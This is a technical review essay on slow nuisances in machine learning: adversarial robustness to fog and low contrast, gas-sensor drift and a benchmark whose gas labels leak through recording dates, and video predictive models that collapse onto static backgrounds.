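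The usual evidence for such a weakness is a result by Ford and colleagues, quoted by Yin and colleagues. At the most severe contrast setting, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 85.66% to 55.29%. The standard network in that result evidently differs from the one in the table, since it scored higher at the most severe setting than the table's network did on average. Still, a drop of 30 points is far more than the loss of clean accuracy can explain.

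The size of the attacker's budget may explain why severe fog and severe loss of contrast do so much harm. If a faint texture changes pixels by 3 steps out of 255, and the shading between an animal and its background changes them by 40, an attacker with a budget of 8 can reverse the texture completely but can only reduce the shading to 32. Training therefore favours strong differences, which in natural images are mostly broad, over faint ones, which are mostly fine detail. But at a fifth of normal contrast, the shading difference is only 8, no larger than the changes the network has learned to ignore.

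### Does reliance on broad patterns make a network robust?

The loss in fog may be avoidable, because recent evidence suggests that robustness to attacks does not come from ignoring fine detail. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) compares networks biased towards low spatial frequencies with networks whose training was guided by brain data. The biased networks shifted much further towards low frequencies but gained only modest robustness.

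The same bias seems to reduce accuracy in fog even without adversarial training. In *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025), a training penalty that favours low frequencies raised average accuracy on corrupted images by 0.3 points but lowered accuracy by 1.9 points in fog and 1.2 points at low contrast. The variant with the best average, 70.3%, lost 5.9 points in fog. *FastDINOv2* (2025) moves the bias in the opposite direction by showing a network low-frequency images first and fine detail later. The network became more robust to brightness, contrast, fog and frost, but more sensitive to high-frequency corruptions.

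Removing the broad patterns can also improve accuracy directly. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that fog heavily modifies low-frequency shortcuts, which are broad cues that happen to predict the label in training, and that removing low-frequency components improved accuracy in mild fog by up to 40%. In Yin and colleagues' ImageNet figures, a high-pass filter raised accuracy from 57.2% to 64.6% in fog and from 44.5% to 49.1% at low contrast, although they write that it made every corruption worse. On CIFAR-10, the filter lowered accuracy in both conditions.

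Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias*, tried to correct the bias within adversarial training. They found that adding an image's high frequencies back barely raises the accuracy of adversarially trained networks. Their module splits the features into fine and broad parts, passes the fine part through a small extra network and recombines the two. A penalty keeps the module from neglecting the fine part. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, rose from 51.69% to 53.76%, and clean accuracy from 85.17% to 85.89%. Fine detail can therefore help under attack, but these figures don't show whether the module also helps in fog.

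Yin and colleagues found that perturbations computed against an adversarially trained network are concentrated at lower frequencies than those computed against a network without adversarial training. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) traces part of the remaining gap between clean and attacked accuracy to low and middle frequencies, and recommends that future defences focus on those frequencies.

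### Putting the weather in the set

Enlarging the perturbation budget is a poor way to account for fog. The haze in the earlier example raised a black pixel by 0.3, or 77/255, which is almost ten times the usual budget. A norm ball that large would also contain images in which the object is no longer recognisable.

Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, a thesis that brings together several earlier papers, instead replaces the norm ball with a learned model of natural variation. This is a generator network G that takes an image x and a short list of numbers δ, and returns the same scene in different light or weather. The goal becomes

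$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\delta \in \Delta} L\big(f_\theta(G(x_i,\delta)),\,y_i\big)$$

The search runs over a few settings of the generator, δ, instead of thousands of pixels. A program can try several values of δ, keep the one with the highest loss and update the weights on the resulting image. Some generators can learn from two unmatched collections of photographs, such as clear and snowy streets, so nobody has to photograph the same street in both conditions.

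Robey also applies learned generators to tissue slides from different hospitals, where differences in preparation act as a fixed nuisance, and claims state-of-the-art generalisation in medical imaging. Another chapter of the thesis relaxes the worst-case requirement so that the network has to withstand only most of the perturbations in the set. This suits a nuisance better than an attack, because nobody is searching for the worst nuisance.

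The benefit depends on how closely the generator resembles the real nuisance. When Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average strength as fog at every spatial frequency, accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. Training on this noise made the network ignore broad patterns, which are weaker in fog but still useful.

Training on real corruptions worked much better. For each corruption, Yin and colleagues trained a network on all the others and tested it on the one left out. Accuracy rose for 12 of the 13 corruptions they could test this way, from 82.3% to 90.2% for contrast but only from 90.0% to 90.6% for fog. Some of these tests were easy because training on speckle noise, for example, prepares a network well for shot noise. AutoAugment did even better on fog, so networks can become more robust to noise without becoming less robust to fog. However,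 AutoAugment does not search for the worst case, so it cannot replace adversarial training where someone may attack the model.

### The leaderboard and the price

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests image classifiers with AutoAttack and also records results from other attacks when they are lower. As of April 2026, its leading CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 93.68% of clean images and 73.71% of images under attack with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The ordinary network listed for comparison scored 94.78% on clean images and 0% under attack, while an adversarially trained network from 2018 scored 87.14% and 44.04%. The second-placed entry scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack lowered this to 73.10%.

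Much of the progress came from training on synthetic images, and the leading network used 300 million. Huang and colleagues also train the classifier's internal features on attacked images to match those of a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise. With 50 million synthetic images, their best CIFAR-10 network scored 95.13% on clean images and 72.03% under attack. On ImageNet, which is harder, their most robust network scored 76.30% on clean images and 56.42% under attack, with perturbations limited to half the size allowed on CIFAR-10.

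Robust accuracy may level off well below 100%. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites a scaling study in which it plateaus near 90% on CIFAR-10, partly because some attacked images also fool people. These results also apply only at the stated perturbation budget. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a small network trained with ten-step adversarial training reached 46.95% at 8/255 but only 11.48% at 32/255, barely above the 10% expected from guessing.

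*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust networks with ordinary ones and found that robustness reduces clean accuracy more than individual papers suggest. The robust networks' clean accuracy averaged 7.6 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points lower on ImageNet than that of ordinary networks with the same or a similar architecture. On CIFAR-100, the average gap was 14.0 points where the architectures matched exactly.

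These averages include many older networks and overstate the current loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the leading network is only 1.1 points below RobustBench's ordinary one. That comparison is uneven, though, because only the leading network was trained on synthetic images. On ImageNet, the ten most robust networks averaged 77.9% accuracy on clean images, 13 points below the best ordinary network.

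Training against the worst perturbation also takes a lot of computation. Ten attack steps and one weight update require 11 forward and backward passes through the network, compared with one in ordinary training. Huang and colleagues trained for 200 epochs (the usual unit of training length) without synthetic images and for 2,000 epochs with 50 million of them. Testing is slow as well. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports that one adversarial example takes dozens of passes, and it evaluates on only a quarter of the CIFAR test images to save time.

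### Guarantees, and inputs with a time axis

Accuracy under AutoAttack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack may exist. A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation within a stated size can change the model's answer. One of RobustBench's older entries, a five-layer network, has a provable accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255 but classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly. Huang and colleagues note that certified methods often slow inference or do worse than adversarial training against actual attacks.

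Randomised smoothing is a certified method that works with large networks. It classifies many noisy copies of the input and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ yields that answer with a probability of at least p, above one half, no perturbation with a Euclidean norm below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change it. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the radius R is 0.32.

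The proof also applies to a video clip or a sensor recording. It does not depend on the timescale of the perturbation, because shuffling the perturbation's frames leaves its norm unchanged. But a slow nuisance can exceed the radius even when it changes each pixel only slightly, because it affects every pixel in every frame. A radius of 0.32 covers a uniform brightening of a CIFAR-10 image by about 1.5 steps out of 255. For a clip of 90 such images, it covers 0.16 of a step, far less than any visible change in daylight.

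Robey's thesis describes a guarantee better suited to lighting and weather. Because the generator is a neural network, a verification program can analyse it together with the classifier and try to prove that the classification stays the same for every δ in a given range. The program replaces each curved function in the networks with straight-line bounds, and tightens the bounds where they are too loose to decide. The tests use MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10. The proof covers only variation the generator can produce, so it excludes real fog that looks different.

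RobustBench ranks only image classifiers, not models for video or other time series. The min-max formula applies to video unchanged, but the computation grows with the length of the clip. If a network processes 90 frames separately, one adversarial training step takes 990 image passes. A designer can narrow the search by choosing a smaller set of perturbations, such as the uniform colour flicker of Pony and colleagues, which has only 270 adjustable numbers in a 90-frame clip. δ would stay constant throughout the clip for a stationary nuisance and vary between frames for a faster one.

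A fixed budget suits drift poorly because drift keeps growing. The ramp used earlier to test the running baseline climbs by 0.001 per frame, so it exceeds a budget of 8/255, or 0.031, after 31 frames, about a second of video. Subtracting the baseline leaves a steady residue of 0.019. Adversarial training on the filtered signal could cover that residue and leave 0.012 of the budget for anything an attacker adds after the filter.

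## Does the nuisance change more slowly than the signal? Evidence from gas sensors

A release of gas lasts minutes, while a gas sensor ages over months, so the nuisance changes more slowly than the signal. Wörner, Eimler and Pein-Hackelbusch (2025), in *Long-term drift behavior in metal oxide gas sensor arrays*, confirmed this difference by recording 62 metal-oxide sensors for a year. In clean air, a sensor's resistance varied by only 0.4 to 1.2% within a day but by 26 to 41% over the whole year (standard deviation as a share of the mean). Subtracting a baseline helps less than these figures suggest, because ageing also changes how strongly a sensor responds to gas. In one popular dataset, the gas can even be identified from the drift.

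### Ageing changes the response as well as the baseline

A metal-oxide sensor contains a thin film, usually of tin dioxide, that a heater keeps at 200 to 500 °C. Oxygen from the air sticks to the film and captures electrons, which raises the film's resistance. A gas such as ethanol or carbon monoxide reacts with this oxygen and frees the electrons, so the resistance falls.

*A Comprehensive Review of Algorithms for Drift Compensation* (2026) describes how this process degrades. Heat makes the film's grains grow, which leaves less surface for the reaction and changes the resting resistance and the sensitivity. Sulphur compounds and silicone vapours permanently block reaction sites. Water vapour competes with the gas for the remaining sites, and humidity changes over hours as well as seasons. *On the Temporal Stability of Analyte Recognition with an E-Nose* tracked one sensor array from 2009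 to 2017 and found clear yearly and daily cycles in its resistance. Even the daily cycle is slow compared with an exposure of a few minutes.

A simple model separates the two effects. If sensor i has baseline $b_i$ and would respond to a gas with $s_i$ when new, its reading is

$$x_i(t) = b_i(t) + k_i(t)\,s_i$$

where $k_i$ is the share of its original sensitivity that remains. Subtracting the baseline leaves $k_i s_i$, not $s_i$. Suppose a new sensor reads 100 kΩ in clean air and 40 kΩ in ethanol, a fall of 60. Two years later it reads 120 and 90, a fall of 30. Subtraction corrects the 20 kΩ rise in the baseline but not the halved response. A logarithm doesn't help either, because the loss of sensitivity affects only part of the reading. In natural logarithms, ethanol lowers the reading by 0.92 at first and by 0.29 two years later.

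According to the review, sensors in one array drift at different rates and in different directions. If one sensor's response to ethanol falls from 60 to 30 while its neighbour's falls only from 30 to 27, the ratio between them changes from 2 to 1.1, which may be the pattern of another gas. If every sensor lost half its sensitivity, the ratios would stay the same, and a program that compares the sensors could still recognise ethanol, although it would underestimate the concentration.

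### A benchmark with the baseline already removed

Most research on correcting drift uses measurements that Vergara and colleagues released in 2012. *Chemical gas sensor array dataset* (Fonollosa, Rodríguez-Luján and Huerta, 2015) describes the procedure. Over 36 months, a computer exposed 16 sensors in a sealed chamber to six gases in random order. For each measurement, the sensors were exposed to clean air for 50 seconds, gas for 100 seconds and clean air again for 200 seconds. The researchers grouped the 13,910 measurements by month into ten batches.

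The public files contain eight numbers per sensor instead of the raw readings. One is the change in resistance from the baseline, and another is that change divided by the resistance in gas (*Anchor PCA*, 2026). The other six are, up to a constant factor, the highest and lowest outputs of three running-baseline filters with memories of about 0.1, 1 and 10 seconds.

Every number in the benchmark therefore already reflects some form of baseline subtraction. Yet according to the review, an uncorrected classifier's accuracy fell from 95% to below 60% over the 36 months. This is strong evidence that subtraction alone isn't enough.

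Part of the fall may come from changes in the mix of gases and concentrations between batches. Batches 3 to 5 contain no toluene, and batch 6 has 606 samples of ammonia but only 29 of ethylene. To account for this when testing for drift, *Anytime-valid goodness-of-fit test by e-spacings* (2026) predicts each response from the gas and its concentration, then tests whether the prediction errors change over time.

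### Learning from how the sensors have changed

Warner, Devaraj and Miikkulainen (2020), in *Using context to make gas classifiers robust to sensor drift*, gave a neural network information about the drift instead of trying to remove it. They left out toluene because of the gaps. From each earlier batch, their program takes one labelled sample of each of the other five gases and joins them into a vector $x_t$. A recurrent pathway processes the batches in order:

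$$h_t = \tanh\big(W_{hh}h_{t-1} + W_{xh}x_t + b_h\big)$$

The weights W and constants $b_h$ are learned, and $h_t$ is a list of ten numbers that summarises the sensors' state up to batch t. The classifier combines the latest summary with the new, unlabelled sample. If past ethanol samples show that one sensor is losing sensitivity, the classifier can account for its weaker response.

For each test batch, Warner and colleagues trained a network with context on all earlier batches. They compared it with the same network without context and with their own version of the method that Vergara and colleagues published in 2012. That method trains a support vector machine, a classifier fitted to leave the widest gap between two classes, on each past batch. It then combines the machines' predictions in a weighted vote, where each machine's weight depends on its accuracy on the latest labelled batch.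 The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Batch tested | Months | Support vector machines | Network | Network with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11–13 | 69.8 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| 4 | 14–15 | 77.7 | 87.5 | 86.9 |
| 5 | 16 | 63.1 | 97.4 | 97.5 |
| 6 | 17–20 | 90.0 | 95.9 | 94.7 |
| 7 | 21 | 82.3 | 79.2 | 82.0 |
| 8 | 22–23 | 93.4 | 83.9 | 86.4 |
| 9 | 24, 30 | 79.4 | 89.6 | 93.9 |
| 10 | 36 | 55.1 | 73.7 | 76.3 |
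| Mean | | 76.4 | 86.9 | 88.2 |

Context raised the network's mean accuracy from 0.869 to 0.882. The support vector machines averaged 0.764, so most of the advantage over them comes from the network itself. Context helped mainly from batch 7 onwards, when it had a longer history, and it slightly lowered accuracy in batch 6. The benefit probably doesn't come from the extra parameters, because a network without context but with the same total size did not do significantly better than the small one.

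The context pathway needs labelled samples from every earlier period, so someone must keep exposing the sensors to known gases. The network without context also trains on those labels, so the experiment doesn't show how accurate either network would be if an engineer calibrated the sensors only once. Even with labels up to month 30, the context network misidentified almost a quarter of the samples from month 36.

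### Naming the gas before its release

In 2013, Vergara and colleagues published a different dataset, with 18,000 recordings from 72 sensors in a wind tunnel. Each recording lasts 260 seconds, and one of ten gases enters the tunnel at 20 seconds. Vergara and colleagues wrote that the measurements ran "in a random order", which could suggest that the order of the gases was random too. Dennler and colleagues checked the times in the file names and found that the experimenters had recorded the gases in separate batches, often weeks apart, and had never alternated them from trial to trial.

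The date of a recording therefore largely determines the gas, and the baseline largely determines the date. Dennler and colleagues trained a support vector machine on a tenth of a second of readings at a time, using a random 80% of the trials, and tested it on the rest. Using only the first tenth of a second, recorded 20 seconds before any gas entered the tunnel, it classified the gas correctly in 94.3% of trials.

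They then subtracted each sensor's average over that first tenth of a second. Accuracy at the start dropped to chance, because the subtraction left every reading there close to zero. Accuracy was clearly above chance at 5 seconds, which was 15 seconds before the release. It reached about 80% at 35 seconds and nearly 100% at 40 seconds, when the gas had probably reached the sensors.

Subtracting a starting value removes an offset but not a slope, and the slopes also differed between recording periods. A running baseline would also leave some of this clue, because the drift it leaves behind is proportional to the slope. Dennler and colleagues suspect that slow recovery from earlier exposures contributes to the drift, along with ageing and poisoning. The preceding trial usually used the same gas, so a sensor still recovering from that trial could help identify the current gas.

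Drift was also strongest near the centre line of the tunnel, where the gas was most concentrated. This suggests that exposure to the gas causes some of the drift. If so, the nuisance depends on the signal, and we can't fully separate the two by how fast they change.

To test how well the sensors identify gases when drift contributes less to accuracy, Dennler and colleagues selected methanol, ethylene and butanol, which were recorded close together in time. They dropped the sensor that drifted most and used a less affected sensor board. Without subtraction, accuracy was about 75% before the release and hardly changed afterwards. With subtraction, it stayed just above the 33% expected from guessing until the release, then slowly rose to slightly above 60%.

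The contrast with almost 100% on ten gases suggests that drift greatly inflated the full benchmark's scores. It doesn't measure the inflation, because the chosen board stood to one side of the gas stream and may have received less gas. The experiment shows that subtraction worked much better where drift and gas were only weakly linked.

In a random split, test recordings come from the same weeks as training recordings, so a classifier can score well by learning the date instead of the gas. Dennler and colleagues found 18 publications that had used the dataset to test gas classification and might have this problem. None described subtracting the baseline or otherwise guarding against drift, and at least one reported 100% accuracy. The studies used different parts of the data and few shared their code, so nobody knows how much drift contributed to each result.

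Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) used the dataset in *A Universal and Robust Framework for Multiple Gas Recognition*. They trained their system on six of the ten gases and tested whether it could recognise the other four as unknown. They split the recordings of the known gases at random and reported a score of 0.9977, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. But an unknown gas in this dataset usually comes from an unfamiliar recording period, so a system could score well by detecting unfamiliar drift. They standardised each sensor's readings, which doesn't break the link between gas and period.

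The 2026 review still calls the wind-tunnel recordings "an ideal testbed" for methods that must cope with ageing sensors. It cites Dennler and colleagues as critics of the 2012 benchmark, but they did not analyse that benchmark.

### Every substance on every day

Wörner and colleagues avoided the wind-tunnel problem by measuring every substance on every recording day, so a classifier can't use long-term baseline drift, which indicates the month, to identify the substance. Their dataset contains 700 recordings of ethanol, diacetyl and 2-phenylethanol from 39 days across 12 months.

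Changes within a day could still be confused with differences between substances, because the 18 daily measurements always followed the same order. Ethanol came first, followed by two strengths of diacetyl, ethanol again and two strengths of 2-phenylethanol. At 20 minutes each, the measurements took six hours, during which the sensors may have warmed up or retained traces of the previous sample.

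Wörner and colleagues reduced this risk by flushing the sensors with clean air for 24 hours beforehand and letting the temperature settle for about 90 minutes. The baseline also varied little within a day, but the wind-tunnel results show that a classifier can exploit small changes. A direct check would be to train a classifier only on the clean-air readings before each exposure, as Dennler and colleagues did, but Wörner and colleagues' published validation doesn't include this.

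In *LDAC-Net*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a network on the earliest days of this dataset and tested it on the latest. It identified the three substances, which are about equally common, with 70.6% accuracy. The best competing network, which used a fixed filter to remove slow change, scored 8 points lower. This split tests long-term drift fairly, but the fixed daily order could still help all the networks.

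### How much of the signal is slow

Zhang and colleagues also measured what such a filter gains and loses. They used SmellNet, a set of recordings of 50 foods and spices from six sensor channels. Each substance has six ten-minute sessions on different days, and the networks trained on five days and were tested on the sixth. The filter subtracts the reading from 25 seconds earlier:

$$y(t) = x(t) - x(t-25)$$

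Filtering raised a recurrent network's accuracy from 27.7% to 53.8% and a transformer's from 37.3% to 53.6%. The first reading of each session had already been subtracted from the unfiltered input, so removing slow change throughout the session helped much more than removing the initial offset alone.

But a metal-oxide sensor takes many seconds to respond and then settles at a new level. While a spice stays in front of the sensor, its signal becomes constant, so the filter removes it. LDAC-Net can preserve some of this signal. It subtracts each channel's mean over a five-minute window and divides by the standard deviation, but a small extra network receives both values and can restore some of the information in them. It then computes differences over 5, 10, 25 and 50 seconds and passes them on together with the undifferenced signal.

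The full network reached 68.2%. When Zhang and colleagues removed the extra network, and with it the mean and standard deviation, accuracy fell to 54.2%. They attribute the 14-point drop to losing the sensor's absolute level, although the missing standard deviation may account for part of it. Without the differences, accuracy was 62.3%. The best system on SmellNet therefore uses both the differences and the slow level, which a high-pass filter would discard.

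### Adapting without labels

Dong, Li and Yajima (2026), in *Sensor Drift Compensation via Olfactory system and Reservoir Computing*, tried to follow drift without new labelled samples. Their method turns each reading into brief pulses and sends them through a network modelled on the brain's smell circuits. The network comes from an earlier paper by Imam and Cleland, one of the 18 that Dennler and colleagues list. The network's output goes to a reservoir, a second network with fixed internal connections and a trainable output layer.

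After initial training with labels, both parts adapt to one unlabelled sample at a time, before the program gives its answer. Connections in the first network change according to the relative timing of the pulses. The output layer uses the gas with the highest score as the label for its update.

Dong and colleagues simulated gradual drift, random drift, failing sensors and sudden changes. Each simulation had 50 stages, with one sample of each of five odours per stage, and the program adapted without labels from stage 11 onwards. Because every odour appears at every stage, knowing the stage doesn't help identify the odour. The full method was the most accurate under all four types of drift. It also beat a reservoir on its own with the same total number of neurons, so size alone doesn't explain the advantage. But the researchers chose the rules for the simulated drift, and real sensors may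 drift differently.

Their test on the 2012 benchmark uses real drift but reports only each method's result for its best-performing gas. That result is a poor measure of how well a method distinguishes all six gases, because a program that always answered "ethanol" would identify every ethanol sample correctly. The gases came in random order, which avoids the wind-tunnel problem, but the method has no independent way to tell drift from a change of gas. If ageing makes ethanol look like acetone, the method will label it acetone and reinforce the mistake, as Tent can do with a confident error.

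A reference gas would give such a program independent information. Dennler and colleagues recommend measuring one at short intervals, and presenting the other gases in random order or in several separate periods. In the earlier example, clean air shows that the baseline has risen from 100 to 120 kΩ, and a known dose of ethanol shows that the response has halved. An engineer can then subtract the new baseline and double the response. The correction is exact for ethanol at that dose, but may be wrong for another gas if ageing has changed the sensor's response to it by a different amount.

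## Does the nuisance change more slowly than the signal? Evidence from models that learn from video

In the wind-tunnel recordings, a classifier could identify the gas from sensor drift because the drift indicated when each recording took place. A model that learns from unlabelled video can fail in a similar way. The background identifies the video, so a model can reach a very low training error by encoding only the background. Here the nuisance does change more slowly than the signal, but common training methods keep the nuisance instead of the signal.

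### Predicting a representation instead of an image

A model that predicts the next frame pixel by pixel has to reproduce every leaf and reflection. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts a summary of the frame instead. An encoder E turns frame $o_t$ into a list of numbers, its representation $z_t = E(o_t)$. A predictor F takes this representation and, in a robot or a game, the action $a_t$, and estimates the next representation. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the average of

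$$L_{\text{pred}} = \big\|F(z_t, a_t) - z_{t+1}\big\|^2$$

A robot can plan with such a model by testing sequences of actions in the predictor and choosing the one whose predicted outcome is closest to the representation of a goal image.

As in slow feature analysis, the encoder can reach zero error uselessly, by giving the same numbers for every frame. Designers prevent this collapse with an extra term that makes the representations in a training batch differ. VICReg requires each number to vary and different numbers to be uncorrelated. SIGReg requires the representations to follow a bell curve in every direction. Contrastive methods require each prediction to be closer to the correct frame than to other frames.

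Differences between videos alone can satisfy these terms in their usual form. Suppose the training clips come from a thousand loading bays, and the encoder outputs a code for each bay's walls and floor. The thousand codes differ, which satisfies the extra term. The code never changes within a clip, so the predictor can copy it without error. Vans are harder to predict, so representing them can only raise the prediction error.

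### A moving dot on a fixed background

Sobal, SV and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, tested this with 17-frame videos of a dot moving in a square. The model received the dot's displacement between frames as the action. They added random noise or a photograph to the frames, and either changed this background in every frame or kept it the same for the whole video. After training on a million videos, they froze the network and trained one linear layer to predict the dot's position from the representations.

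Every method located the dot when the background changed. When the background was fixed, VICReg and the contrastive method SimCLR both failed, even though the researchers tuned them separately for each type and strength of noise. A model trained to reconstruct the frames still located the dot in backgrounds up to 1.5 times as bright as the dot. Under changing random noise, however, this model failed unless the researchers retuned it, while the JEPA methods needed no retuning.

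In another test, each video contained three dots. The table gives the error in each dot's position, where the square has sides of length 1.

| Method | Dot moved by the action | Dot moving at random | Stationary dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.066 |
| SimCLR | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
| Reconstruction | 0.021 | 0.182 | 0.026 |
| Predicting the action | 0.035 | 0.298 | 0.272 |
| Trained on the true positions | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
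| Always guessing the centre | 0.304 | 0.304 | 0.289 |

The models had to predict all later frames from the first frame and the actions, so even the network trained on true positions has an error of 0.180 for the random dot. Sobal and colleagues conclude that VICReg and SimCLR captured only the stationary dot, which is slightly too strong for SimCLR. Its error for the random dot is close to the lowest in the table, so it probably recorded roughly where the moving dots started, but not where the actions moved the controlled one.

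### Negatives from the same video

Gulati and Nemenman traced the contrastive failure to the choice of frames for comparison. For a predicted representation ẑ, the contrastive loss is

$$\ell = -\log\frac{e^{s(\hat z,\,z)}}{e^{s(\hat z,\,z)} + \sum_{z^-} e^{s(\hat z,\,z^-)}}$$

where s measures similarity, z is the representation of the correct frame, and the z⁻ are representations of other frames, called negatives. The negatives usually come from other videos. Gulati and Nemenman took them from other moments in the same video.

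Suppose an encoder records only the background, and two representations score 10 if their backgrounds match and 0 if they differ. With 16 negatives from other videos, the loss is 0.0007, close to the minimum of zero. With the 16 other frames of the same video as negatives, all 17 candidates score 10 and the loss is ln 17, or 2.83, the same as guessing at random. The encoder can then lower the loss only by recording something that changes during the video.

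The comparison cancels whatever stays constant, just as subtracting the average cancels the effect of a telephone line, but it does so only during training. In use, the dot encoder processes one frame at a time and has no baseline that could cancel a still object. An encoder that learned to locate vans from clips of moving vans should therefore still locate a parked one.

Under fixed noise, the dot's position was almost unreadable when the network was trained with the usual negatives. With same-video negatives, the error stayed close to that of a network trained on the true positions, at every noise strength tested. Gulati and Nemenman found the same pattern using a different architecture and real videos of a swinging pendulum, 1,000 for training and 200 for testing. When they limited the representation to two numbers, the points formed a ring that followed the pendulum's angle. Fixed noise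 broke the ring into a separate cluster for each video, and same-video negatives restored the ring.

The dot results are somewhat optimistic, because Gulati and Nemenman report the best of 50 training configurations for each noise setting. They needed the true positions to choose it, which someone with unlabelled video wouldn't have. Same-video negatives have a precedent in *Contrastive Representations for Temporal Reasoning* (2025), which used negatives from the same trajectory for Rubik's Cube and the puzzle game Sokoban.

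### When the noise changes over the length of the video

Gulati and Nemenman also varied the noise's correlation time τ. When the negatives came from other videos, the error in the dot's position rose steadily with τ. When they came from the same video, the error was low for very fast and very slow noise but peaked where τ was close to the video's length of 17 frames.

At τ = 17, the correlation between noise patterns is 0.94 for neighbouring frames and 0.39 for the first and last frames. The noise is predictable from frame to frame but changes enough to tell the frames apart, so recording it lowers the loss. At τ = 1,000, the correlation between the first and last frames is still 0.98, so the noise barely distinguishes them. At τ = 1, the correlation drops below 0.01 within five frames, so little of the noise can be predicted.

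The peak was barely visible when the noise was up to about twice as strong as the dot. With noise three times as strong as the dot, longer videos shrank the peak but never removed it. Longer videos did not help when the negatives came from other videos.

Gulati and Nemenman interpret their method as a temporal filter, which favours features that change neither too fast to predict nor too slowly to distinguish frames. They compare it with the Wiener filter, the linear filter that recovers a signal from noise with the smallest average squared error. At each frequency f, the Wiener filter multiplies the input by

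$$H(f) = \frac{S(f)}{S(f) + N(f)}$$

where S and N are the power of the signal and of the noise. If the noise has a quarter of the signal's power at every frequency, H is 0.8 everywhere. The filter then turns both down by 20% and separates nothing.

The dot experiment supports this comparison only indirectly. Gulati and Nemenman did not vary the dot's speed, yet the peak moved with the length of the video. They attribute the shrinking peak to the extra data in longer videos, which lets the encoder use clues other than correlation time. The dot's shape could be one such clue, since the dot is a smooth blob and the noise differs from pixel to pixel.

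They also note that both systems are small and that each video must show enough of the possible motion. The encoder can't learn about swinging from a video of a pendulum that hangs still. If a video covers more than one full swing, the pendulum returns to the same state, and the loss may push apart two representations that should be equal.

### Why varied representations don't prevent the failure

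Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026), in *H-JEPA*, call an encoder slow-feature collapsed if its representation is constant within every episode (one continuous recording). They measure how close an encoder is to this state by the share of variance that lies within episodes:

$$\chi = \frac{\text{variance within episodes}}{\text{total variance}}$$

At complete collapse, χ is zero.

They prove that an extra term cannot rule out this collapse if it depends only on the overall distribution of representations, as in VICReg and SIGReg. Suppose the term penalizes any departure from a bell curve. The encoder can map each background to its own point so that the points together form a bell curve, and the predictor can copy the point from frame to frame. Both the extra term and the prediction error are then zero. The proof assumes that backgrounds vary continuously, but a large finite number of backgrounds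 gives nearly the same result. If every video has the same background, there is only one point and the construction fails, which explains why these models can work well in simulations with a single fixed scene.

Some of the motion in a scene can't be predicted even from the full state of the scene and the next action, for example because objects collide. Representing that motion adds at least this unpredictable part to the prediction error, while representing the background adds nothing. Collapse is therefore always among the best solutions, but not necessarily the only one. A robot arm that follows its commands exactly is as predictable as a wall, and the theorem doesn't determine which of the two a network will learn to represent.

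Zhang and colleagues trained networks on DROID, a collection of videos in which people operate robot arms remotely, with scenes, lighting and objects that vary between episodes. The networks learned to represent the wall. Without a remedy, every run collapsed, at all the SIGReg strengths they tried, and in the runs that lasted beyond 50 passes through the data, χ ended between 0.8 and 1.6%.

### Predicting the action

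Their remedy is inverse dynamics, which trains an extra network I to work out the action from two successive representations:

$$L_{\text{action}} = \big\|I(z_t, z_{t+1}) - a_t\big\|^2$$

If the representation never changes within an episode, the network's best prediction is that episode's average action. When actions are rescaled to a variance of 1 and are unrelated to the background, the error averages at least 1 per component of the action. This error has a weight of 50, so collapse adds 50 to the total loss.

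Zhang and colleagues tested the remedy by comparing the gripper's planned path with the path the human operator chose. Identical paths score 100%, and not moving scores 0%. Without the action term, the score peaked at 8.4% during training and then fell to −81%, while with the term it reached 30.7%.

This evidence comes from real video, but no robot carried out the plans. The score comes from 16 clips that the researchers chose for good lighting and clearly visible objects. In a simulated task where they could check the outcome, most plans that reached the minimum score needed for success still failed to grasp a cube.

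Inverse dynamics also tends to lose information about whatever the actions don't affect. In the three-dot test, it located the controlled dot but hardly did better than guessing on the stationary one. *MotionJEPA* (Karmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows the same effect in a version of the video game Pong in which the actions control both bats. The table gives the error in reading each element from the representation, where 1 means no better than always guessing the average.

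| Model | Ball | Bats | Scoreboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel, a JEPA with SIGReg | 0.999 | 1.002 | 0.003 |
| LeWorldModel after tuning | 0.163 | 0.018 | 0.012 |
| Inverse dynamics | 1.001 | 0.002 | 1.002 |
| MotionJEPA | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.004 |

LeWorldModel represented the slowly changing scoreboard but not the ball. Tuning recovered most of the ball's position, but even the tuned model failed to represent the cactus in a game where the player jumps over one, with an error of 0.990. The inverse-dynamics model represented only the bats. A car trained with inverse dynamics might represent the effects of its own steering but miss a pedestrian.

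MotionJEPA trains an extra network that takes the representations of two frames and predicts a summary of the difference between the frames. Subtracting one frame from the next is a temporal high-pass filter, but MotionJEPA uses the result only as a training target. The encoder still receives whole frames, and SIGReg encourages it to keep slow content. LDAC-Net, the best system on the SmellNet recordings, similarly uses both differences and the slow level. Unlike inverse dynamics, the extra network doesn't need recorded actions as training targets, although MotionJEPA's predictor still takes actions as input.

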